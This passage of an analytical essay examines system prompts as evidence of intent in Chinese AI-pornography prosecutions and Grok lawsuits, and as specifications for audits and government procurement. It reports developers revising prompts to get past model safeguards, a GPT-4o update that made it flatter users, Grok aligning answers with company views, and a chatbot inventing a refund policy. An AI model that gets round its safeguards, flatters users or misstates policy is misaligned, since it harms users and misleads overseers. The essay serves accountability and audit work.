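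The court also took the wording of the prompts as evidence of the defendants' state of mind. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the court relied on phrases such as "explicit sexual content is allowed" and a statement that the model could be unconstrained by morality, ethics or law. South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* quotes a similar line that a defence lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, gave to a reporter. The line listed several kinds of adult material, including explicit sexual content, and ended with "are expected".

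"Allowed" and "expected" may come from two instructions or from two translations of one. "Allowed" would suit a developer who wanted romantic conversations and didn't want the model to break off whenever one became sexual. "Expected" is closer to a request for sexual content. To infer purpose from a single verb, a court would need the original text in the language the model received.

Both versions show at least that whoever wrote the prompt had thought about sexual content and decided not to prevent it. That rules out the most innocent explanation, that the developers didn't know their app could produce it.

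The court also had evidence from outside the prompt. The defendants promoted the app with a ranking of popular characters and rewards for their creators. They reviewed the characters' background stories, but did not substantively check what users and the model wrote to each other. They had not carried out the required security assessment or registered the service. This evidence makes the court's reading of the prompt more convincing, because a company worried about obscene chats would have had good reason to read some of them.

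Zhou said that his client had edited the prompts to make the AI "more dynamic" and better at meeting users' emotional needs. He also pointed out that the app was already running when China introduced its interim rules for generative AI in July 2023. According to *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026), the court answered that the defendants worked in the industry and knew about the rules. The date of each revision would have been useful here, because a permissive sentence added or strengthened that autumn might show a willingness to break the rules, while one written in May 2023, before the rules existed, could not.

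The court also rejected the defence's account of the edits. Investigators had found that the defendants adjusted the system to make sexual conversations go more smoothly, not to improve its performance. Cao does not describe the evidence for that finding. The strongest evidence would be successive drafts alongside the replies the developers were reading at the time. If they saw the model refuse a sexual request and then added a sentence to prevent refusals, the reason for the edit would be fairly clear. If they saw it give dull answers about a user's day and rewrote the character's personality, that would support Zhou.

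### Whether AlienChat's prompts caused the chats

Police randomly selected 150 paying users and had their 12,495 chats examined. Of these chats, 3,618 (29%) were obscene, and 141 of the 150 users (94%) had at least one obscene chat. Users averaged about 83 chats each, 24 of them obscene. Obscene chats were therefore routine among paying users, though the sample can't show how the app behaved for people who never paid.

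The figures do not show what caused the pornographic chats. Zhou argued that the foreign models of the time were prone to producing pornographic replies regardless of the prompt, and he said that testimony from technical experts supported this. Users also testified that they had steered conversations that way. The prompt, the models or the users could therefore have caused the chats, and most likely all three contributed.

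The two sides seem to have meant different things by "cause". The first court said that without the repeated changes to the prompts, the model would not have kept producing obscene content. Zhou asked for an experiment to find out whether the same prompts would necessarily lead to pornography. Both could be right, because the changes could have been necessary for the model to keep producing obscene content without guaranteeing that it would.

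Zhang reports that 71% of the sampled chats were not obscene, which is enough to answer Zhou's question: the prompts did not necessarily produce obscenity. To test the court's claim, an expert would have to run the same models with and without the disputed sentences. If the share of obscene chats had stayed near 29% without them, the court's finding about causation would have been wrong, whereas a fall to 2% would have refuted Zhou's argument that the models were to blame.

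The experiment would have been difficult by 2026, since the models dated from 2023 and 2024 and might no longer have been available. Users also respond to what they read, so a different first reply changes the rest of the conversation. An expert could fairly replay users' opening messages, but not whole conversations.

Chinese courts have asked for similar proof in copyright disputes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, explain that people who claim copyright in AI-generated work need records of how they made it, and that their claim is weaker if the same prompts can't reproduce the output. In September 2025, the month of the AlienChat convictions, the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim because the records were incomplete. It would be odd to demand less proof of the link between prompt and output from a prosecutor seeking a prison sentence than from someone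 claiming copyright. But the copyright claimant has to prove a creative contribution to one particular work, while the prosecutor needs only to show that the prompts made obscene chats possible or much more common.

As with the kettle shop's refund rule, no result could have proved what the developers intended. Even if the sentences caused all of the obscene chats, whoever wrote those sentences might have underestimated how obscene a model's replies would be.

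### The AlienChat appeal

The appeal opened at the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court on 14 January 2026. One of the main issues was how far the prompts had affected the output. According to the defence's account, reported by 刘 (2026) in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, the judges considered the technical principles complicated enough to discuss whether authoritative experts should explain them. They said that the evidence had to be fully examined before closing arguments could begin, and adjourned the hearing.

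An expert testified at the second hearing, on 21 May. According to 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026), Zhou told reporters that the court had found the expert and that the testimony mainly covered technical matters, such as whether the models had obvious defects. The testimony bears on the defence's claim that the models were prone to such output. What AlienChat's prompts added is a separate question, because a model with weak safeguards may still behave much worse when its instructions tell it to ignore morality.

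On 3 December 2026 the court convicted both defendants of producing and disseminating obscene materials for profit and left their sentences unchanged. The newspaper reports of the verdict do not give its reasons or mention an experiment. The judges evidently did not think the defence's account justified an acquittal or a shorter sentence. They may have decided that the prompts caused the obscene chats, or that the developers were responsible for what their service delivered, whatever the cause.

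Prosecutors charged the defendants with disseminating obscene materials, but after a long disagreement about how to classify their conduct, the first court convicted them of producing such materials instead. The court accepted that private conversations between one user and a machine lacked the usual features of dissemination, but it considered that the developers had played a decisive part in making the content by writing the prompts. 刘 describes the finding about the prompts as a main reason for the change of offence.

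Legal scholars disagreed about whether the developers should be held responsible for the output. Yan Erpeng of Hainan University argued that they had provided a tool and at most helped users make pornography, and he questioned punishing the helpers when nobody had charged the users. Zhu Wei of the China University of Political Science and Law replied, in effect, that private chats stop being a private matter when a commercial platform produces them on a large scale. A court can assign responsibility for output without deciding what the developers intended when they wrote the prompts. A conviction for a service's output is therefore not always good evidence that the court inferred a purpose from its prompt, although the first AlienChat court did.

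### The Yuyao developers

While the AlienChat appeal was pending, a court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, convicted six people over a similar service. The evidence of what the developers had planned was much better than in the AlienChat case.

法治日报's *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports that in July 2024 a programmer named Zheng, who worked on AI for a large games company, came across a foreign chatbot for sexual conversation and decided to make money from a similar one. He recruited colleagues and people he had met online. Their service opened on a platform outside China in January 2025. Customers paid to choose a character, which came with its own instructions, and generated sexual text. They could then spend points on images of varying explicitness.

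| | AlienChat | Yuyao |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised or planned as | Companionship and emotional support | A copy of a sexual chatbot |
| Income | Over 3.63 million yuan | About 170,000 yuan |
| Obscene share of the sample | 29% of 12,495 chats | Over 72% of 12,500 still images |
| Longest sentence | 4 years | 3 years 10 months |
| Appeal | Both defendants appealed | None |

The defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, so the defendants had "substantive control" over the output. It found a direct causal link between the defendants' conduct and the obscene images. Zhu Zhanglin, the judge in charge of the case, said the defendants had continually written and revised system prompts and kept probing the model's restrictions until they got past them. In her view, they had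 turned a general tool into one for producing obscene material.

Repeatedly rewriting a prompt is good evidence of intention but weaker evidence of control. Somebody who revises a prompt ten times has usually found that earlier versions didn't do what they wanted, which shows that they could not simply dictate the model's replies. They gained control, if at all, with the version that worked. The high proportion of obscene images suggests that the Yuyao developers did gain control.

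The argument about the framework is also too broad, because it applies to any honest company's software. Every customer of the kettle shop, for example, acts within a framework that the shop built. The Yuyao framework was incriminating because of the plan behind it and a feature that sold explicit images for points. An investigator who had only the prompts would have seen instructions to get round a safety filter, which a security researcher or a novelist might also write.

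Zhu Zhanglin said that when courts use the number of images to measure guilt, they should make some allowance for how easily AI produces material in bulk. She also said they should distinguish public distribution from closed exchanges with a single user. That distinction is slightly at odds with the verdict in Shanghai, where the appeal court added dissemination to a case about private chats.

Prosecutors in China will probably rely on prompts again. 张 (2026), in *大厂程序员利用AI模型制作淫秽物品牟利 被处有期徒刑*, notes that on 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published an opinion on AI disputes. The opinion provides for criminal liability when using AI to produce, sell or spread obscene material amounts to a crime. Investigators would still have to show what the people behind a particular prompt were trying to do.

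### Complaints over Grok's images

In the United States, plaintiffs have quoted Grok's system prompt in a lawsuit over sexual images. The claims below are allegations, which plaintiffs can make in a complaint before anyone has tested the evidence.

On 16 March 2026 three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in a federal court in California, alleging that its model had produced sexual images of them. Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser (2026), say the complaint alleges that xAI deliberately designed Grok to create sexually explicit content and marketed a "Spicy Mode" to attract users. They also say xAI configured the system prompt to assume "good intent" when users mentioned "teenage" or "girl".

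FindLaw describes the quoted text a little differently. It says the lawsuit includes prompts and safety instructions that xAI posted in November 2025, which told Grok to "assume good intent" by its users and placed "no restrictions on fictional adult content with dark or violent themes."

Instructions for assistants often include a general presumption that users mean well, because a chatbot that suspects everyone is tiresome to use. A presumption attached to words that may describe a child is much harder to defend. A court would need to see where the phrase appears in the prompt and read the lines around it. The words "fictional" and "adult" also help xAI, because the plaintiffs are real people and were minors, so the permission, read literally, doesn't cover the images they complain of.

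Unlike most people who quote a system prompt, the plaintiffs can quote one that the company itself published, so xAI can't easily call it a forgery or deny knowing what it contained. They may still have trouble showing that the prompt affected their images. Quartz reports that the images allegedly came from a third-party app that had licensed xAI's model. The makers of such an app can often write their own system prompt, so the one xAI published for Grok may never have reached the model. A log of the app's requests would show whether it did.

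The plaintiffs also allege in their complaint that xAI deliberately licensed its technology to app makers, often outside the country, and so "could attempt to outsource the liability" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026). If that is right, the division of instructions between companies would itself be evidence of intent. But software companies license their products for many ordinary reasons, and evidence that xAI did so to shift liability would have to come from contracts and internal messages about why it chose the arrangement.

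An earlier class action, filed on 23 January 2026, alleges that xAI understood the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). The prompt could support this claim if it showed that xAI had considered sexual images of real people. User complaints, and the dates when managers saw them, would be more direct evidence of what xAI knew.

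The March complaint alleges that xAI refused to adopt precautions that every other major AI company used against child abuse images. But NPR (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI, like xAI, released updates to their image tools in 2025 that let users strip people down to bikinis. Although this failure is different and less serious, it suggests that a company could release a tool with dangerous gaps without having planned them. By July 2026, Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused NPR's request to put a woman in a bikini, and a free version of Grok returned an error.

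Under some laws, prosecutors may not need an instruction that asks for harm. The University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?* describes research led by the computer scientist Steffen Herbold, which concludes that technology companies can be prosecuted under German law if they tolerate users generating such material. A prompt with no rule against sexual images of children would then be useful evidence mainly when combined with proof that someone at the company knew what users were making and could have stopped it.

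## Using a system prompt as a specification for audits

A regulator can check whether the kettle shop's software follows its system prompt even if they can't prove what anyone at the shop wanted. The prompt then serves as a behaviour specification, a written statement of how a product should behave that an auditor can test it against. For the refund rule, the auditor only has to check whether customers who ask twice get an offer, not why Tom or Priya wanted the rule.

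### What the auditor needs

A prompt file is rarely enough on its own.

| What the auditor needs | What can happen at the kettle shop without it |
|---|---|
| A dated version | The auditor judges Ruth's conversation by a rule that the shop added later |
| A record of changes, with reasons | Nobody can tell whether a new sentence was meant to fix a fault |
| Every layer that reaches the model | The shop fails a test because of a message from the model's provider |
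| Instructions specific enough to fail | "Be fair about refunds" passes whatever the assistant does |
| A rule for conflicts | Two instructions call for different replies, and the shop can defend either |

In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann and colleagues propose that companies routinely record what changed in a prompt, when, why and on whose authority, along with the expected effects and a plan for undoing the change. The expected effects are especially useful to an auditor because they can turn out to be wrong. If a shop recorded that it expected its refund rule to get more customers to accept a replacement without annoying them, the auditor could compare that with the complaints.

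Conflicts between instructions are easy to miss in a long prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian version of a page with the published prompts for one Claude model, includes an instruction to avoid asking more than one question per reply. Under another instruction, when someone asks how much medicine to give a child without mentioning the child's age or weight, Claude should ask for both. "How old is your child, and how much do they weigh?" follows the second instruction but may break the first, because it could count as one question or two. The difference wouldn't matter to a parent, but an auditor who plans to count questions has to decide how to count them before the test.

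### One testable instruction and one vague one

The same prompt tells Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". A program can search for those, although the auditor still has some decisions to make. A reply that quotes a user's "honestly" probably shouldn't count, and "avoids" may leave room for an occasional lapse. Suppose the auditor decides in advance to ignore quotations and to pass the model if it clearly uses the words in fewer than 5% of replies. In an invented test, 12 of 400 replies contain one:

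```
rate         = 12 ÷ 400 = 3%
95% interval = 0.03 ± 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 400) ≈ 1.3% to 4.7%
```

The whole interval is below 5%, so the model passes. With 18 such replies, the interval would run from about 2.5% to 6.5%, so the auditor would need more replies before giving a verdict.

The prompt's last line is "Claude's outputs are reasonably concise." To test that on the same 400 replies, the auditor might set a word limit. Perhaps 20 replies exceed 300 words and 180 exceed 150, so the result depends on a number that isn't in the prompt. A better test would have three people judge whether each reply is longer than the question needed. If a majority finds 60 replies too long, the rate is 15%, far above the 5% limit, and the model fails.

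But it has failed the auditor's reading of the instruction, and Anthropic could fairly answer that "reasonably" allows for more than that. The company isn't at fault for the vague wording, because it wrote the sentence to get good replies from a model. A strict limit of 150 words would be easier to audit but would spoil some answers. A company can keep the vague sentence and separately give the auditor examples of replies that it considers too long. The auditor can then test against those examples, and the company has committed itself before seeing the results.

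### What companies publish

Few companies publish enough for an outsider to audit their products this way. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies in November 2025 and found that only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading products.

Anthropic's archive is the more useful of the two for dating a prompt. For Claude Opus 5 it has versions from 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026. The first lacks the section on children's medicine. The last, published six days after the American midterm elections, adds a paragraph on helping people decide how to vote. Anthropic gives no reasons for the changes on the page, so readers have to guess. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed a long new section on lyrics in the prompt for another model, Claude Fable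 5.1. The section appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and he doubts that this was a coincidence. He may well be right, but only Anthropic's own records could confirm it.

The published text is also only part of what the model receives, as the comparison with leaked copies suggested. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the archive contains one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that Anthropic doesn't publish. An auditor who tested Claude with web search on would be checking it against the wrong prompt.

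An outsider can find some of the gaps by reading closely. The Opus 5 prompt lists six kinds of reminder that Anthropic may send Claude during a conversation, such as a "cyber_warning", but doesn't include their wording. Comparing versions can reveal other gaps. The Fable 5 prompt allowed Claude to use a special tool to end an abusive conversation after one warning. Willison found that the Fable 5.1 prompt no longer mentioned the tool, but when he asked the model about it, the model gave detailed rules for using it and attributed them to blocks of text that follow the core prompt. Models can be wrong about their own instructions, so this isn't proof. But it fits Anthropic's statement that it uses unpublished versions, and it is a good reason not to assume that a company has dropped a rule because it no longer appears in the published text.

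xAI's repository covers a layer that Anthropic's archive leaves out. According to the Future of Life Institute, it includes the text that xAI puts in front of the prompts of developers who use its models. If the kettle shop built its assistant on Grok, the shop could read instructions there that it would otherwise never see. xAI has also sometimes given its reasons. In July 2025 it explained that Grok had been trying to align its answers with the company's views, and it linked to the changes it had made. Willison picked out the most relevant one, a new line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis".

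However, xAI may not keep the repository up to date. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository's activity, showed that the last change was six months old. That may be why Willison (2026) described Anthropic in April as the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products. An outsider can compare the date of the last change with the release dates of new Grok models, but can't tell whether xAI left its prompts unchanged or stopped publishing them. In July xAI released the code of its coding product, Grok Build, including its prompts, one of which contained an instruction not to reveal it. Willison (2026) found that xAI had uploaded everything at once, so there was no history to examine.

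Unlike a system prompt, OpenAI's Model Spec isn't text that a product receives, though its ranking of instructions provides a rule for many conflicts. OpenAI publishes the basic instructions for Codex, its coding agent, but the Future of Life Institute found no published system prompt for ChatGPT. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, contrary to the Model Spec. OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage quickly, but nobody could have learned the new wording from the Model Spec. An auditor can use the Model Spec to argue that a reply was wrong, but not to find the instruction that caused it.

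### Testing models against published specifications

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned three company specifications for language models into tests. They argue that a company's model should at least satisfy that company's specification when another copy of the model is the judge.

The researchers split each specification into separate statements. For each statement, GPT-4.1 proposed situations where it would matter and then wrote messages a user might send. One statement in the Model Spec is that the model should be rationally optimistic, and one of the situations was a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. A good reply would be encouraging without promising success. The researchers kept 20 messages per statement, checked a small sample by hand, and sent all the messages to 16 models from six developers. A judge model then read each reply alongside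 the statement and decided whether the reply complied.

| Specification | Statements | Test messages | Score of the company's own model, judged by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution (2023) | 49 | 980 | 0.816 |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | 46 | 920 | 0.759 |
| Google DeepMind's rules for Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot | 23 | 460 | 0.64 |

Ahmed and colleagues stress the gap of nearly 20 percentage points between the highest and lowest scores. All three companies also fell short of full compliance, Anthropic by 18 points, OpenAI by 24 and Google by 36. These figures are not failure rates in everyday use, because the researchers chose messages that would produce both good and bad replies. They used GPT-4.1 to choose them, which may have made the test harder for that model than for its rivals. The scores are a poor guide to which company best keeps its word, since each was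 tested against a different set of rules. The method is now more useful than the scores, because newer models have replaced all of those tested.

The method's main weakness is that it uses a model as the judge. A model that misunderstands a rule may write a bad reply and then approve it. Ahmed and colleagues checked for favouritism by averaging the verdicts of three companies' models, and the scores barely changed, but all three judges can still make the same mistake. Most models scored badly on the Model Spec's statement about preventing imminent harm, and in one example the judges gave failing scores to replies that explained how to perform CPR, even though those instructions could save a life.

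The statement is at least as much to blame as the judges, whom the researchers criticize for following its letter and missing its spirit. Under the statement, a model should give a disclaimer and generic advice, and avoid advice that could injure somebody if it were wrong. A human judge who had to apply those words strictly might also have failed the CPR instructions. So somebody has to read the failed replies to find out whether a low score means that the model behaved badly, that the judge misread the rule, or that the company wrote a rule it wouldn't want anyone to follow.

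An auditor could test the kettle shop's prompt in the same way. For the rule about injuries, the test messages might describe a scalded hand, a child who pulled the kettle over, and a customer who complains that the price "really hurt". The assistant should transfer the first two to staff but not the third. A person should decide the right answers before any model judges the replies.

### What users want to know

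Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 English speakers about their attitudes to system prompts. About 12% had not known or suspected that system prompts exist. After seeing real examples, 89% wanted some transparency about them and 79% wanted some influence over them, though only 8% wanted to edit them freely. The complete prompt was the most popular form of disclosure (27%), followed by a summary (23%).

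Lin and colleagues later cited this survey as showing that nearly 90% of users "demand greater transparency". This slightly overstates the result, because the 89% includes 21% who wanted transparency only in certain situations, such as when asking for legal or medical advice. The sample was also small, and almost half of the respondents used AI every day. People who say in a survey that they want to read a prompt may never open one that is 3,000 words long. Neumann and colleagues suggest a short public guide to a prompt's priorities, with the full details in the product's settings.

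However, 73% of the participants considered security risks a valid argument against publishing prompts, and 57% thought the same of possible misuse.

### Confidential review

That argument is stronger for some sentences in a prompt than for others. If the kettle shop's prompt told the assistant to skip the usual checks on cheap kettles, publishing that instruction would attract false claims. The same concern doesn't justify hiding "Never mention the legal deadline", because only customers with a right to a refund could take advantage of knowing it. Worrying about competitors is also reasonable, although the extraction studies suggest that a determined rival can already learn roughly what a prompt contains.

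Lin and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers would submit their prompts to independent auditors before releasing a product. The auditors would check the prompts in confidence for problems such as manipulation and conflicts of interest. Prompts that met the standard would receive a certificate that anyone could look up. Developers whose prompts fell short would get a detailed report and advice on how to fix them.

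This would be a clear improvement for most products. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 23 of 30 AI agents provide no data from third-party testing. Confidential review would also let an auditor see the instructions that a company has the best reasons to hide and would never publish. But the public would have to trust the auditor, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may need oversight themselves because their work often lacks clear, enforceable standards. An auditor also has a reason to be lenient if the kettle shop pays them and could replace them next year.

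Certificates would also go out of date quickly. A certificate for the Claude Opus 5 prompt of 30 October would have been current for ten days. Neumann and colleagues found that xAI edited one Grok prompt on three days in a single week. Auditors could review only the changed lines, but a small change can matter a great deal, as the words "only" and "twice" do in the refund rule. At the least, a certificate should identify the exact text, the model and the date, so customers can tell whether it still applies.

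Auditors would have to test the assistant as well as read its prompt. Lin and colleagues mention a customer-service chatbot that invented a refund policy, for which a tribunal held the company responsible. They argue that explicit instructions to stick to the facts could have reduced the harm. That is plausible, but certifying a prompt with such an instruction would be worth little if nobody had checked what the chatbot told customers.

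### Prompts written for the auditor

Once a certificate depends on a prompt, a company has a reason to put its awkward instructions somewhere else. The kettle shop could submit this:

```
You are the returns assistant for {shop_name}.
Treat every customer fairly.
Follow the returns policy below.
{returns_policy}
```

The auditor would find nothing wrong with it. After the review, the shop's program could fill the last gap with the old refund rule and the ban on mentioning the legal deadline. The shop could also move the rule into the code behind `issue_refund` or train it into the model. In each case, the shop would still be using the genuine certified text.

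Some policies never appear in a prompt. Lin and colleagues cite leaked internal guidelines from Meta that permitted its chatbot personas to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. A reviewer who had asked only for the system prompts might never have seen that document.

An instruction outside the system prompt isn't by itself evidence of deception. Companies have good technical reasons to split up their instructions, such as sending the rules for a tool only when the tool is available. The rules Willison traced for ending a conversation may be an example. Neumann and colleagues warn that standards for prompts could turn into "compliance theatre", and a standard that covers only the system prompt would give companies an incentive to move text out of it.

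The auditor can make it harder to hide instructions outside the certified prompt by asking the company to list everything that shapes a reply, including the text inserted into the prompt's placeholders, reminders sent during a conversation, the tools' code and any extra training. A false answer would be a lie to the auditor, which is easier to prove than the purpose of a vague sentence. The auditor can also compare a random sample of logged requests with the certified prompt. Neither check would catch an undisclosed rule that the company had trained into the model, so the auditor still has to test the finished product. Some tests should use ordinary customer accounts, because a company that can identify the auditor's account can give it a different prompt.

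## What governments ask about system prompts

Unlike customers and outside researchers, governments can require disclosure by contract or by law. The United States has mainly used contracts, while the European Union has used a voluntary code that accompanies its AI Act. Both mention system prompts by name, but neither requires companies to publish them.

### The American order on neutral models

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", calls for accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, unless the user asks for those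 judgments or can readily find out about them.

For that last exception, the order directed the government's budget office to let vendors show that they are open about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. A vendor can therefore offer evaluations and keep its prompt private.

A vendor that discloses its prompt may be admitting to a slant rather than proving that it has none. Suppose an assistant's prompt contains the line "Present nuclear power as the best answer to climate change." The vendor would probably breach the neutrality principle if it hid that line from users, but it might satisfy the exception if it let them see it.

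Prompts are useful evidence here because of the word "intentionally". A model can pick up a slant from its training data unintentionally, but somebody at the company chose to use a prompt with that line in it. A prompt without such a line doesn't clear the vendor, which could have trained the slant into the model on purpose.

### What agencies must request and what they may request

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, whose director, Russell Vought, supplied them that December in a memorandum to all agencies. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, sets out two levels of disclosure:

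| Every agency must request | An agency may also request |
|---|---|
| The acceptable use policy | System prompts, especially on how the model handles uncertain or disputed information |
| Summaries of the model, system or data, known as cards | Results of the vendor's bias tests, with the methods |
| Guides for users | Tools for adding the agency's own instructions |
| A way for users to report bad outputs | Controls added by a vendor that didn't develop the model, including its system prompts |

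No agency has to ask for a system prompt. Neumann and colleagues point out in *Prompt Governance?* that cards usually don't include one, so an agency that requests only the minimum will probably never see it. The memorandum lets each agency decide whether to ask, based on how it plans to use the model. It suggests that a model for the public may call for more documents, and that neutrality will probably matter less than accuracy in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

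The memorandum also recognises that the company selling a model often didn't make it. Vought tells agencies to allow for resellers that can't get the developer's prompt, though a reseller can still disclose any instructions it added itself.

One item on the optional list lets an agency ask whether the vendor changed anything to comply with another government's rules, including those of an American state. The answer could matter a great deal to someone reading a prompt for intent, because a sentence that a regulator required, or that the developer added to win a federal contract, is weak evidence of what the developer wanted. For example, a company might write "Be politically neutral" out of conviction or only to make the sale.

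Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The memorandum advises them to make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. It doesn't bind national security systems, and it expires after two years unless the office's director decides otherwise.

### Contract clauses in 2026

These terms bind a vendor only once an agency puts them into a contract. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to the department's contracting officers with the same title as the memorandum, provides a clause for this. The letter took effect on 8 May and covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function. It excludes the contracts under which companies manage and operate the department's sites, because the rules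 are difficult to apply to research.

The clause makes the memorandum's optional request a standing right. Whenever the government asks, the contractor must provide "information sufficient to describe" the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model's behaviour. Such a description may reveal less than the prompts themselves. If the kettle shop had to describe its refund rule, it could write "The assistant offers replacements and refunds", which is true but leaves out "only" and "twice". An official who wanted the exact words would have to argue that no summary was sufficient.

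The phrase "materially affect" causes a second problem. A contractor could leave out an instruction that has little effect on its model's output, even though the instruction can be good evidence of what its author wanted.

The clause is stricter about behaviour. The assistant's default replies must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint, regardless of intent. The contractor must test for bias, where feasible with pairs of prompts that differ only in their political side. A tester might ask for the best case for a carbon tax and the best case against one, then compare how thorough the replies are. The contractor must also recheck its compliance every year. If it fails to correct a violation in time, the department may withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or pursue termination.

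A Lawfare commentary warns that such a standard is hard to enforce because chance affects what a model writes. The department would therefore need to compare rates over many pairs.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, changed its approach twice in 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause from March, mentioned system prompts only to settle who owned them. Any prompt submitted by the government or on its behalf would count as government data. The contractor would normally have to delete it when the contract ended, so a later investigator would depend on the agency's copy.

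The June draft, as quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), banned intentionally embedding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output and listed system prompts among the methods. To prove a breach, the government would have had to show that the replies were slanted and that someone intended them to be.

Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had major objections to the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". The final clause drops the draft's ban. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited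 ideological content", and may suspend use of the model at any time.

This makes intent less important, because an agency that finds slanted replies can stop using the model without establishing who wanted them. The prompt would still help to show whether the vendor made reasonable efforts, since a vendor could hardly claim to have done so if it had told its model to favour one party.

Contractors must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias or weakens safeguards. Adding a few words to a prompt could trigger this duty, because it depends on a change's effect, not its size. But a contractor that doesn't test its changes may never notice one it has to report.

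The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, which lets the agency depart from its purchasing regulations before formal rulemaking. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change again.

### The European code and guidance elsewhere

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Companies that provide general-purpose models can use it to help meet their duties under the AI Act. The Code is voluntary, so breaking it would not by itself break the Act.

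According to Neumann and colleagues, the Code's chapter on safety and security applies to advanced models that pose systemic risk, meaning they could do large-scale harm. It calls for a model specification that includes the principles the model should follow, their order of priority, the topics it should refuse and the system prompt. The teams that evaluate the model should receive this specification.

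Evaluators can use a prompt to test a model, which is more useful than just filing the prompt away. If the specification lists a certain poison among the topics to refuse, they can ask the model about that poison. They can also distinguish a model that fails to follow its instructions from one that never received them. But the specification covers the provider's model, not every product that other companies build with it. If a kettle shop used the model, for example, the evaluators would not see the shop's refund rule.

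Guidance from other countries mostly concerns how public bodies should handle their own prompts. Britain's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in December 2025, tells public projects to document their system prompts along with their models and data. Two earlier British documents, a playbook for government and a cybersecurity code, cover attacks that bypass a system prompt. Singapore's draft *Starter Kit* for safety testing, from June 2025, proposes testing how a system prompt affects an application's behaviour, such as whether it discloses private data or blocks too many harmless requests. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which is trying out language models to evaluate bids for government work, plans to control and document changes to its prompts so that others can replicate the results.

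### Two assumptions about prompt text

Those documents and the American order and memorandum are the eight that Neumann and colleagues found when they searched for policies that explicitly address system prompts. They read the documents to work out what each government expected a prompt to achieve, then compared those expectations with the research.

The review covers 287 papers from 2022 to 2025, screened from 923 records returned by a database search. It lists each paper's claims about system prompts, the goal each claim concerns, and whether prompts helped or hindered that goal. Six of the eight goals it identifies concern the system: alignment with people's values, ease of control, adaptability, performance, stability and security. The other two concern the prompt itself: writing and maintaining it, and auditing it.

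There are both supporting and critical claims for every goal. An assistant's behaviour is "governed entirely by the system prompt", according to one paper, and users are "essentially operating blind", according to another. Some researchers recommend long, specific prompts, while others recommend short ones.

Such disagreement shows that a regulator can't look up how reliable system prompts are in general, so somebody has to test the product in question. It doesn't show that system prompts fail, because two papers can both be right about different models or tasks. The review collected claims without weighing the experiments behind them or tracing how the claims changed over time, and the leading models of 2026 follow system prompts much better than those in many of the papers.

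Neumann and colleagues conclude that governments assume a reader can infer intent from a prompt's text and accurately predict the model's behaviour from it. They find that neither assumption reliably holds.

Their evidence is much stronger against the second assumption, because most of the claims they reviewed are about what prompts do to models. Whether a reader can tell what a prompt's author wanted is a different question, and the history of a single program such as PromptLock is better evidence on it than a survey of technical papers.

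Of the American documents, the executive order relies mainly on the first assumption, since it treats disclosure as a way for developers to be open about judgments they have built in. The memorandum also relies on the second, because it suggests looking at prompts to learn how a model responds when information is incomplete.

Neumann and colleagues notice that the memorandum mentions system prompts under every heading of its optional list except model evaluations. They infer that the drafters thought reading the prompt was enough. The arrangement of a list is weak evidence for that, especially since this list also lets agencies request bias test results. The more serious gap is that the memorandum doesn't call for vendors to run those tests with the prompt they disclose, so a vendor could test its model with one prompt and sell it with another.

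The researchers also argue that better models alone won't solve the problem, because the prompt would still be only one part of a layered system. This is right, though better models do reduce it for an official who has the whole prompt stack.

### A good prompt with little effect

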